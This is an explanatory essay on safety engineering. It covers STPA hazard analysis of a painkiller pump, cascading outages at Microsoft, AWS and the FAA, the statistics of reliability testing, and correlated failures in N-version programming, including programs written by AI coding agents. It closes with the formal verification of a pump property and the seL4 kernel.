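|---|---|
| The pump does not give it | The patient is in severe pain and the pump refuses |
| The pump gives it in the wrong situation | The patient already has a lot of the drug in the blood |
| The pump gives it too early or too late | The last dose has not yet taken full effect |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The pump goes on running after the full dose |

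Finally, they ask how each of these could happen. In the second row, the pump might have the wrong time since the last dose, which would lead them to the midnight subtraction. A nurse might have injected the drug by hand, and the pump gets no feedback about injections. Or a visitor might press the button because the patient looks uncomfortable in his sleep. This last case reveals an unwritten assumption that only the patient presses the button. A heavily drugged patient falls asleep and stops pressing, so the button works as a safety device only if nobody else touches it.

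The analysts can then write new requirements. For instance, nurses must enter every injection into the pump, and a sensor must stop the pump if the patient's breathing becomes too slow. Each addition must be analyzed in the same way, because a sensor that slips off a finger could stop the pump and leave the patient in pain all night. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar cycle in the traditional process. A system to put out fires in an aircraft's electronics bay brings new hazards, so the engineers repeat the analysis until they find no more.

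With STPA, analysts could find the nurse and visitor cases without assuming a broken part, but somebody had to know that visitors press buttons. Even with the four questions as a guide to where to look, a team that had never been on a ward might fill in the whole table and still miss the visitor.

The usual objection to STPA is that its benefit is hard to measure. It is meant to prevent accidents, which are so rare in fields like aviation that a company could use it for decades without seeing a difference. STPA also gives no probability of failure, so a manager can't tell how much risk an extra month of analysis has removed. Its supporters reply that when teams have applied STPA and older methods to the same system, they have found additional dangerous scenarios with STPA, many involving software or people and no broken part. This is some evidence for the method, but finding more scenarios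 doesn't necessarily make a system safer, since the extra ones may be trivial. The people who run such comparisons are also often keen on STPA.

The lack of a probability seems a weaker complaint. AECL had a probability for the Therac-25's computer selecting the wrong energy, but a list of ways that could happen would have been more useful. Companies also don't have to wait for crashes to measure whether STPA helps. Atherton (2005), in *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability*, a thesis on aircraft engine controls that Leveson supervised, notes that despite the industry's good safety record, engineers still find many design and requirements errors during and after development. Those errors are common enough to count, so a manufacturer could use STPA on only some projects and compare how many requirements errors turn up late, although it would need a fair number of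 similar projects before the difference meant much.

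## How do small faults combine into a large outage?

Leveson's hazard analysis examines how each command, taken one at a time, could be dangerous. Large computer networks can also fail when several conditions, each harmless alone, coincide, and the automatic systems that should contain the failure can then spread it. Two such failures occurred on consecutive days in November 2026, one at Microsoft and one in the network that US air traffic controllers use. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine computing incidents from that week. Press reports didn't attribute any of them to an attack. Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that work to fix vulnerabilities was behind the outages, but Hochstein found explicit reports of such work only for the NSA's own incident.

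### The Microsoft 365 outage

On 12 November 2026, at 16:20 UTC, users began to lose access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The disruption lasted until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, though it varied by region and some people had access on and off. It also affected Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, and the dashboards that administrators use to manage their organisations' computers. Press reports collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) mention doctors who couldn't send patients updates about medication changes.

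The trouble was in the gateway servers, the computers that stand between users and their mailboxes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version of 20 November, blames a latent Windows defect in a configuration that Exchange Online used. Some of the detail comes from a preliminary report five days earlier, which Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, describes. Together they give this sequence:

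1. In July, Microsoft released an update for the gateway servers. It passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.
2. By 12 November, nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had about 16 per cent more work.
3. Teams traffic moved over to the gateways that carried Exchange Online.
4. North American traffic reached its daily peak.
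5. Under this load the fault made a server stop responding. The system automatically sent its traffic to other servers, which had the same fault and stopped responding too. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

Microsoft's explanation of the outage changed. During the outage it said that increased traffic was not the cause, but its final report lists peak traffic among the three conditions that triggered the fault. Microsoft also attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before in its preliminary report, then to planned maintenance in the final one. The final report is probably the best guide, but it is Microsoft's account of its own failure.

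The fault involved lock contention. When many tasks share a piece of data, a program uses a lock so that only one can change it at a time while the others wait. A processor with more cores can run more tasks at once, so more of them can end up waiting for the same lock. On the gateway servers, this contention used up the processor and memory. Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. The contention was milder there, so these machines were an easier test for this fault, although software that copes on a weak machine should normally cope on a stronger one.

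Engineers usually deal with a bad update by rolling back to the previous version. This works best when the trouble starts soon after the change. Here the change was months old, and Microsoft said its normal methods couldn't reverse it quickly. CrowdStrike's remedy of releasing updates in stages wouldn't have helped much either, because this update had already run everywhere for months without a problem.

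Automatic recovery failed because Microsoft had not designed it for so broad a failure, and because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers again whenever they came back. Engineers eventually wrote an update that restored the old behaviour of the Windows code. According to Microsoft's public statements, service returned gradually, with checks at each stage.

### How losing a few servers overloads the rest

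An invented example shows how the three conditions could matter only in combination. A service has 100 servers that share the load equally. Because of a latent fault, each server stops responding if it gets more than 1,000 requests a second. Users send 60,000 requests a second at quiet times and 80,000 at the peak. A second service adds 10,000, and maintenance takes 14 servers offline.

| Conditions | Requests per second | Servers | Load on each server |
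|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 80,000 | 100 | 800 |
| Peak and maintenance | 80,000 | 86 | 930 |
| Peak and extra traffic | 90,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Maintenance and extra traffic | 70,000 | 86 | 814 |
| All three | 90,000 | 86 | 1,047 |

Any two of the conditions leave every server below its limit, so a team that tested each condition alone and then every pair would find nothing wrong.

With all three, one server stops first, perhaps because it gets slightly more than its share of requests. The other 85 then receive 1,059 requests a second each. Once half of the 86 have failed, the rest receive 2,093 each, so every failure makes the next one more likely. Engineers call this a cascade. Sending traffic away from a failed server is sensible when the others have spare capacity, but here it makes them fail too.

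If each server could handle 1,500 requests a second without the fault, 60 servers would be enough for the whole load, and the service could lose another 26 of its 86 without overloading the rest. This is how Microsoft can say both that the three conditions together were within the normal range and that they brought down the gateway. The fault had used up the safety margin, and nobody could see that until the service needed the margin.

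### Failures that outlast their trigger

The invented service can stay down even after the maintenance is over, the extra traffic has gone and the peak has passed. All 100 servers are available again, and users are making only 60,000 requests a second, or 600 per server. But most software retries failed requests. If it makes three attempts in all and every attempt fails, the servers receive 180,000 attempts a second, or 1,800 each. They all stop again, so the requests fail and the software keeps retrying.

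Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, use the term "metastable failure" for a failure in which a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. They drew their examples from a decade of running very large systems, and found that these failures can happen without any broken hardware, configuration error or bug. The feedback often comes from a feature added to make the system more efficient or reliable. Retries are a typical case, since they help when one request in a thousand fails but do harm when all of them fail.

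The invented service gets stuck under a simple condition. Let *C* be the number of requests it can handle each second, *D* the number that users want each second, and *r* the number of times each request is tried when everything is failing.

- A working service keeps working if *D* is no more than *C*.
- A failed service stays down if *rD* is greater than *C*.

With *C* = 100,000 and *r* = 3, any demand between about 33,000 and 100,000 satisfies both conditions. The service can be up or down under the same demand, depending on what happened earlier. Bronson and colleagues call a system in this range vulnerable. It may run for years without trouble, and many operators choose to keep their systems in this range all the time because it makes better use of their machines.

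Engineers have to break the loop, for instance by turning away most of the traffic until the servers have recovered. To avoid getting stuck at a demand of 80,000, the operator could buy at least 240 servers instead of 100. Limiting retries to a tenth of normal traffic would be much cheaper, since the worst case would then be 88,000 attempts a second, which 100 servers can handle.

Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause, because many different triggers can set off the same loop. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon, welcomes the paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering and health care already know such problems well. His criticism seems fair. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations,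 including at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade. Companies choose which reports to publish, so these figures don't give the true rate.

Finding a loop in advance is harder. Bronson and colleagues left open how to build systems that resist metastable failures nobody has seen yet. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combined mathematical models of queues with simulations to predict the conditions in which a simple service becomes vulnerable. But an engineer who gives such a model the wrong limit for each server, such as the one Microsoft's tests would have suggested, will get the wrong answer.

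Microsoft's outage only partly fits the definition. The failure outlasted one of its triggers, peak North American traffic, which can't have continued for 24 hours, and waiting requests knocked out servers as the servers came back online. But the Windows fault remained until engineers removed it, and the published accounts don't show how long the overload would have lasted without it.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

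An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, is a clearer example. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes two separate failures, the second of which was metastable.

The first, late on 19 October 2025 Pacific time, involved DNS, the directory that converts names such as web addresses into the numerical addresses of computers. AWS used an automatic system to update the directory entries for DynamoDB, one of its databases. One program wrote plans listing the right addresses, and three copies of another program put the plans into effect. The copies ran independently in different places, so that if one failed, another could carry on.

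1. One copy was running unusually slowly and was still working through an old plan.
2. A second copy put a much newer plan into effect, then started deleting plans that were long out of date.
3. The slow copy wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked earlier that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by now the result of that check was out of date.
4. The second copy deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

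This is a race condition, like the one in the Therac-25. It left the system in a state that the automatic programs couldn't repair, so engineers restored the entry by hand about two and a half hours later, at 2:25 in the morning.

The second failure began when DynamoDB came back. Another AWS system keeps track of the physical machines on which customers' virtual servers run. It holds a lease on each machine, which it must renew regularly using DynamoDB. Many leases had expired during the outage, and the system now tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so the system made no progress even though DynamoDB was working again. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse".

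The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, which cleared the queues, and the leases were back by 5:28. Other backlogs kept parts of the service from working normally until the early afternoon. The missing directory entry caused the first two and a half hours of the outage, and most of the rest came from so many things starting again at once.

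### The FAA ground stop

On 13 November 2026, the day after Microsoft's outage began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. Radar and radio signals had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. The FAA reported more than 12,000 cancelled flights (Scribner, 2026, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*).

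The source seems to have been a new router, a device that directs traffic across a network, at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the account that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. Technicians first tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. When they returned on 13 November, a flaw in the fibre-optic line made the router hard to configure, but the technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a cascade on a backup copper line, and a flood of messages spread across the network to the control centres.

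L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had published a different explanation a few hours earlier. It said an "incompatibility" between two types of router had triggered the flood. According to NewsTalk 1320 KWHN's *FAA Ground Stop Blamed On Router Incompatibility* (2026), the company said a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. L3Harris has asked the router's manufacturer to change the software, and says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control.

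Bedford mostly blames the installation and L3Harris mostly blames the equipment, but both could be right. The forced installation would explain why the trouble started in El Dorado that day, and an incompatibility would help explain how one remote site could affect most of the country. Some evidence suggests that the equipment mattered. Another router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned, and the FAA has since switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

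The FAA measured the flood at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or at most 250 a second, which modern equipment would handle easily. Parts of this network are old, and the FAA thinks the flood may have overloaded them.

This may not have been a metastable failure. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked traffic from the Arkansas and Texas sites, which suggests that the routers were still causing the flood. If the flood had been sustaining itself, blocking its source would probably not have stopped it.

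### Are such accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators can't see as they happen. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. In such systems, a few small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. He also warned that extra safety devices can make things worse, because each one adds new interactions.

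Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with remarkably few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, a nuclear power company and air traffic control. In what they called high-reliability organisations, people train constantly, treat small anomalies as warnings, and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it, whatever their rank. Backups work there because people maintain them and practise using them.

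Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of close calls with American nuclear weapons, and mostly agreed with Perrow. In 1968, for example, a bomber crashed near the early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was there to watch the base, as a backup in case the radar's communications failed. If it had hit the base, the radar and its backup would have gone silent together, which could have looked like a Soviet attack.

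Both theories are hard to refute. Defenders of high-reliability theory can say that an organisation that has an accident wasn't really a high-reliability organisation, and Perrow's supporters can say that one without accidents has been lucky so far. Outages are also a biased sample, since they leave out the days when the same systems absorbed a fault without anyone noticing.

Even so, the three outages support Perrow's account of how such failures start. In each case, individually harmless conditions combined, and a measure meant to improve reliability contributed to the failure. These measures were the rerouting of traffic at Microsoft, the independent copies at AWS and the backup line in Arkansas. An even clearer case occurred at Workday, a payroll and personnel service, on the same day as the ground stop. According to Hochstein, services at the company's disaster recovery site unexpectedly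 wrote to its live databases.

The tests that would have prevented these outages are easier to identify afterwards, even if each outage had an ordinary fault behind it. Microsoft's report says that the three conditions would have done no harm without the Windows defect, and a load test on a machine with more cores might well have exposed that defect. But a service with 50 conditions that can each be present or absent has 19,600 possible combinations of three conditions, and nobody knew beforehand that these three mattered.

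The Berkeley group has the stronger argument about how far a failure has to spread. On 13 November about 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and they all landed safely because the FAA stopped departures and controllers had procedures for losing contact. The network's maintenance did not meet the same standard. A high-reliability organisation would have investigated anomalies like the failed installation in October and the malfunctioning router in Texas before a technician tried again.

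"Inevitable" is therefore too strong a word for outages of this size. Engineers can't list every combination of small faults, but they can loosen the coupling between parts of a system so that a combination they missed does less damage. AWS's engineers did this by hand when they limited incoming work, and L3Harris did it by cutting off two sites. A limit built into the network on connection attempts from each site could have done the same within seconds, if engineers had tested it as carefully as the equipment it protected.

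## How much reliability can testing show?

Microsoft's gateway update passed its load tests and then ran for more than three months without trouble. A record like this is evidence that software is reliable, and under certain assumptions engineers can calculate how strong that evidence is. It can be strong enough for many business systems, but it is far too weak for an airliner's flight controls.

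### Zero failures in *n* tests

Suppose that a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in real use. It handles one randomly chosen input correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a tester runs *n* tests and sees no failure, *p* may be low, or the tester may have been lucky. To limit the part that luck can play, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

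- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
- For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A tester who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the program fails on fewer than one input in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of tests needed is 3 divided by the failure rate. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Littlewood therefore asks for about 4,600 failure-free tests to support the same claim, and 46,000 to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. Engineers ran about that many tests on the computers designed to shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England in an emergency.

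"95 per cent confidence" means that a program worse than 3/*n* would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that fewer than 5 per cent of the programs that pass are bad. If a company tests 1,000 programs with a *p* of 3/*n* and 50 perfect ones, about 50 of the bad programs will pass by luck, so about half of those that pass will be bad. How much a clean test shows therefore depends partly on what one had reason to believe about the program beforehand.

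### What the calculation assumes

The test inputs must have the same mix as the inputs in real use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent. The painkiller pump with the midnight fault is a worse case, because 3,000 button presses during office hours would never trigger the fault.

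The tests must also be independent. A control program that reads a steady temperature ten times a second processes 36,000 inputs an hour, but they are nearly identical. Bishop found that inputs that trigger a fault tend to lie close together, so thousands of neighbouring readings may all miss it. For a system like Sizewell B's, engineers therefore count each whole emergency, not each reading, as one test.

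Finally, somebody has to notice the failures, and Horizon's false shortfalls were harder to recognise than a crash. If the tester recognises only a fraction *d* of the wrong answers, the rule gives a limit on *d* × *p*, so the limit on *p* rises to 3/(*dn*). Missing half of the wrong answers doubles the limit.

### One failure in a billion missions

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, applied this kind of calculation to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. They calculated the expected wait for a single failure with different numbers of copies running at once. The last column below applies the rule of three to the same target.

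| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure | Failure-free running needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. Computing has become much cheaper since then, and a million simulated copies would cut the wait for one failure to about 14 months. But the simulator would have to reproduce the operational profile, meaning the right inputs in the right proportions, including situations that a real aircraft meets once in a billion flights. Nobody has records of most of those situations, so testers would be limited by their knowledge of the profile rather than by running time.

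Testing faster than real time helps if a system gets few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system that gets one input a day would take only 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight controls get about ten inputs a second, and programs that handle inputs slowly usually do so because each one needs a lot of computing. Checking whether each answer is right may take even longer.

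### Why fixing faults doesn't close the gap

The discussion so far assumes that the program stays the same throughout the test. In practice, programmers fix faults as they find them, so the time between failures usually gets longer. Engineers can fit a formula called a reliability growth model to that trend and use it to estimate the reliability of the latest version without testing it from scratch.

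Butler and Finelli fitted a model of how repairs reduce failures to data from an earlier experiment. One program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth, and the fitted line implied that each repair divided it by about four. At ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion target requires a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the model, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running. For the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates depend on a trend seen over a handful of repairs continuing exactly for many more.

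Growth models work for more modest targets, but Littlewood describes a law of diminishing returns. On one command and control system, testers had found 40 faults after 1.8 hours of running, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 20.7 hours, nearly 12 times as long, they had found 130 faults, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds.

Adams's 1984 figures for IBM systems, with their many faults that each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years, help explain this. The pattern was much the same in all nine products. For the first product, one can work out how much each group of faults contributes to the total number of failures:

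| Average time before one fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,600 or 5,000 years | 63% | 2.4% |
| Between 16 and 500 years | 35% | 32% |
| 5 years or less | 1.9% | 66% |

Testers usually find the most troublesome faults first, because those cause failures most often. Programmers could remove the 63 per cent of faults that cause failures least often and prevent only one failure in 40. Each repair also risks introducing a new fault. Suppose a programmer fixes a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average, and the fix might introduce one that causes a failure every 19 months, like those in IBM's most troublesome class. If the chance of that is greater than about 1 in 3,000, the repair makes the program less reliable on average.

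It can be sensible to leave a rare fault unfixed, unless the failure could kill someone or an attacker could trigger the fault deliberately.

Littlewood considers bad fixes the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, since most of the models assume that every fix works. The cautious alternative is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the tests since the last repair. If a reactor protection system failed on test 45,000, the count would restart at zero after the repair.

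### What other evidence can add

Before testing a program, engineers know who wrote it, how carefully colleagues reviewed it and how similar programs have performed. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with test results. They first use what they know to judge how likely different failure rates are, then revise those probabilities as results come in.

In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used a simple Bayesian argument to show how little confidence a failure-free record justifies by itself. Suppose someone initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, then sees a system run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has worked for a year therefore has a 50:50 chance of working for another year. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be as low as one in a billion, *t*₀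 has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, the same impossible figure as before.

Prior evidence can be added to this formula as if it were extra running time. If the developers' record is worth *b* failure-free hours, the probability becomes (*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*). Prior evidence worth 500 hours can help a good deal when the target is 1,000 hours. For the aviation target, 10,000 hours of testing would provide one millionth of what is needed. The rest would have to come from prior evidence, so anyone who accepted the claim after the test would have had to accept it before.

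It is hard to justify so large a *b*. Littlewood points out that surprisingly little data exists on how reliable software from any particular development process turns out to be. Better data would still give only an average for the process, and the next program might be worse. At Sizewell B, the experts had evidence from development, analysis and intensive tests, though the tests did not represent real emergencies. They agreed that together this evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 emergencies, but not the one in 10,000 originally required.

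Software can still be extremely reliable. Littlewood mentions recent airliners whose service records have supported the claims made for them. But a large fleet needs a few years of carrying passengers to accumulate that evidence, and no test could run for as many hours.

### Several versions and a vote

Another approach is to build a very reliable system from moderately reliable programs. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs all run on the same input, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two fail on the same input.

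How much voting among three versions of a program improves reliability depends on how often they fail on the same inputs. If each version fails on one input in a million (*p* = 10⁻⁶) and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3*p*² = 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one input a second, this is about one chance in 93 million of a failure in an hour. If the three versions always fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help and the chance is about 1 in 280.

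Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at the Universities of Virginia and California each to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students used the same specification but worked separately. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

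Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 inputs, a figure derived from the test statistic in the paper. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and checked for only one of the two. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for these mistakes, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

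Programs can also fail together when their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version has a 10 per cent chance of getting any one of them wrong. Every version handles all the other inputs correctly, so its overall failure rate is one in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they both fail on 1 per cent of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs and 100 times as often.

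### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, who later co-wrote the definitions of fault, error and failure, had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles. He and three former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

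Avižienis called the development process casual and thought that more rigorous methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, a much lower rate than any published for the UCLA experiments, though they admitted that the UCLA tests may have been deliberately difficult. The programs' quality doesn't show whether a better process would have made the failures independent, but the critics had no data showing that it would.

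The critics had also run their own experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. As Knight and Leveson point out, it didn't test independence. A voting system fails when two programs are wrong on the same input, and different faults can cause that as well as identical ones. Avižienis also argued that Knight and Leveson's problem was too small to give the programs much room to differ, since its specification was 6 pages long and the UCLA one was 64. But the UCLA specification was long partly because it prescribed the algorithms, which left its programmers less freedom. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities later rejected independence too, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it.

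Mark Joseph, another critic, made the better point that if two versions give different wrong answers, neither wins the vote. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that gives no answer has still failed. That is right for a program that must keep an aircraft in the air, but some systems have a safe state, and disagreement can trigger it. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red.

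Voting greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data, and they never concluded that it was useless. A single version failed on about one input in 1,400 on average, while three versions with a vote failed on one in 25,000. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed on about one input in 900,000. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the reliability by a factor of more than 30.

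A manufacturer can't easily measure the right factor for its own system either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. The manufacturer might then conclude that the versions failed independently and that the system failed only about three times in 100 million hours, which would make it look more than 300 times as reliable as it was.

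### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Writing the same program several times used to be expensive, so only a few critical systems used N-version programming. AI coding agents, which write, run and revise code with little supervision, have made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with these agents, using the original specification. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

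Of those 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs were programs written in different languages and at different companies.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions to it during training, including wrong ones.

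Ron and colleagues still call N-version programming with agents a useful strategy, because taking a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But much of that reduction came from one very bad program, which caused 10,469 of the 18,597 failures and which any two others could outvote. Voting helped much less with the geometry mistake, because often at least two of the three versions made it. All the programs that OpenAI's Codex agent got through the acceptance tests had no observed failures, so on this task a user would have done better to pick one of those than to take a vote among three programs chosen at random.

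Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a broader study of smaller problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to 12 models. On ordinary tests, 66 per cent of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, 72 per cent did. A vote among five solutions raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

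It is less clear whether the problem will get better or worse as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their sample had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, but many of their 12 models were small or already old. Goel and colleagues (2025) found instead that models' errors became more alike as their capability rose. Ghanem (2026) reports that finding in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which deals with what happens when one AI model writes code and another checks it.

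A mistake gets through if the writer makes it and the checker misses it. Suppose 20 of every 100 tasks are hard. The writer makes a mistake in half the hard tasks and in none of the easy ones, so its error rate is 10 per cent. The checker would miss half the mistakes in hard tasks and none in easy ones, an average of 10 per cent across all tasks. Multiplying the two averages gives an expected rate of undetected mistakes of 1 per cent of tasks, but the true rate is 5 per cent, because all the mistakes are in the tasks where the checker is weak.

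Ghanem proposes measuring how independent a checker's failures are from the writer's by comparing how often the checker misses the writer's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from elsewhere. In the example, the checker misses 50 per cent of the writer's mistakes and 10 per cent of mistakes spread evenly over all the tasks, so the ratio is 5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the failures were independent. Nobody has yet measured this ratio across writing, defending and testing code, and Ghanem offers only a hypothesis that AI models fail together in all three roles. The evidence that they fail together when writing code is much stronger. A company that uses one model to write its software and a similar one to review it could run Ghanem's comparison on a few hundred known mistakes before relying on the review.

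## What do proofs, guards and assurance cases add to testing?

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, including those that nobody thought to test. In formal verification, engineers state mathematically what a program should do and prove that the code does it, usually with a computer checking each step.

### A proof about the painkiller pump

The pump's original program subtracted one clock time from another and dropped any minus sign, so the pump could give a dose too early after midnight. Suppose a programmer changes the program to add 1,440, the number of minutes in a day, whenever the subtraction gives a negative number. The property to prove is that the pump never gives a dose less than 30 minutes after the previous one.

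Let *g* be the true gap in minutes and *d* the gap that the program computes.

1. Clock times leave out the date, and the program's result always lies between 0 and 1,439. So *d* is what remains of *g* after taking away all the whole days.
2. Taking away whole days can't make a number larger, so *d* ≤ *g*.
3. The program gives a dose only if *d* ≥ 30. In that case *g* ≥ *d* ≥ 30, so at least 30 minutes have passed.

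These three steps cover every pair of clock times, more than two million in all. The same argument fails for the original program. When midnight falls between the two times, the program can compute a gap longer than the true one, so step 2 is false. An engineer who attempted the proof would have found the fault at that step, without having to guess that midnight mattered.

The proof holds only if the stored time is the time of the last dose. This is an invariant, a condition that every part of the program has to preserve. If the routine that dims the screen overwrote the stored time by mistake, the patient could get an early dose even though the subtraction was correct. The engineers therefore have to check the whole program for anything that could break the invariant.

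The property also rules out only doses that come too early, so a pump that never gave a dose would satisfy it. It doesn't cover the case where a patient presses the button 24 hours and ten minutes after the last dose and gets nothing because the program computes a gap of ten minutes.

### The seL4 kernel

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved far more about a real program, a very small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, in which programmers write individual processor instructions. The team described the kernel's behaviour at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed version that adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code itself. They proved that each level behaves as the one above it allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, and it always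 does what its specification describes.

People using the kernel had found 16 faults in it before the main proof of the C code began. The proof exposed another 144.

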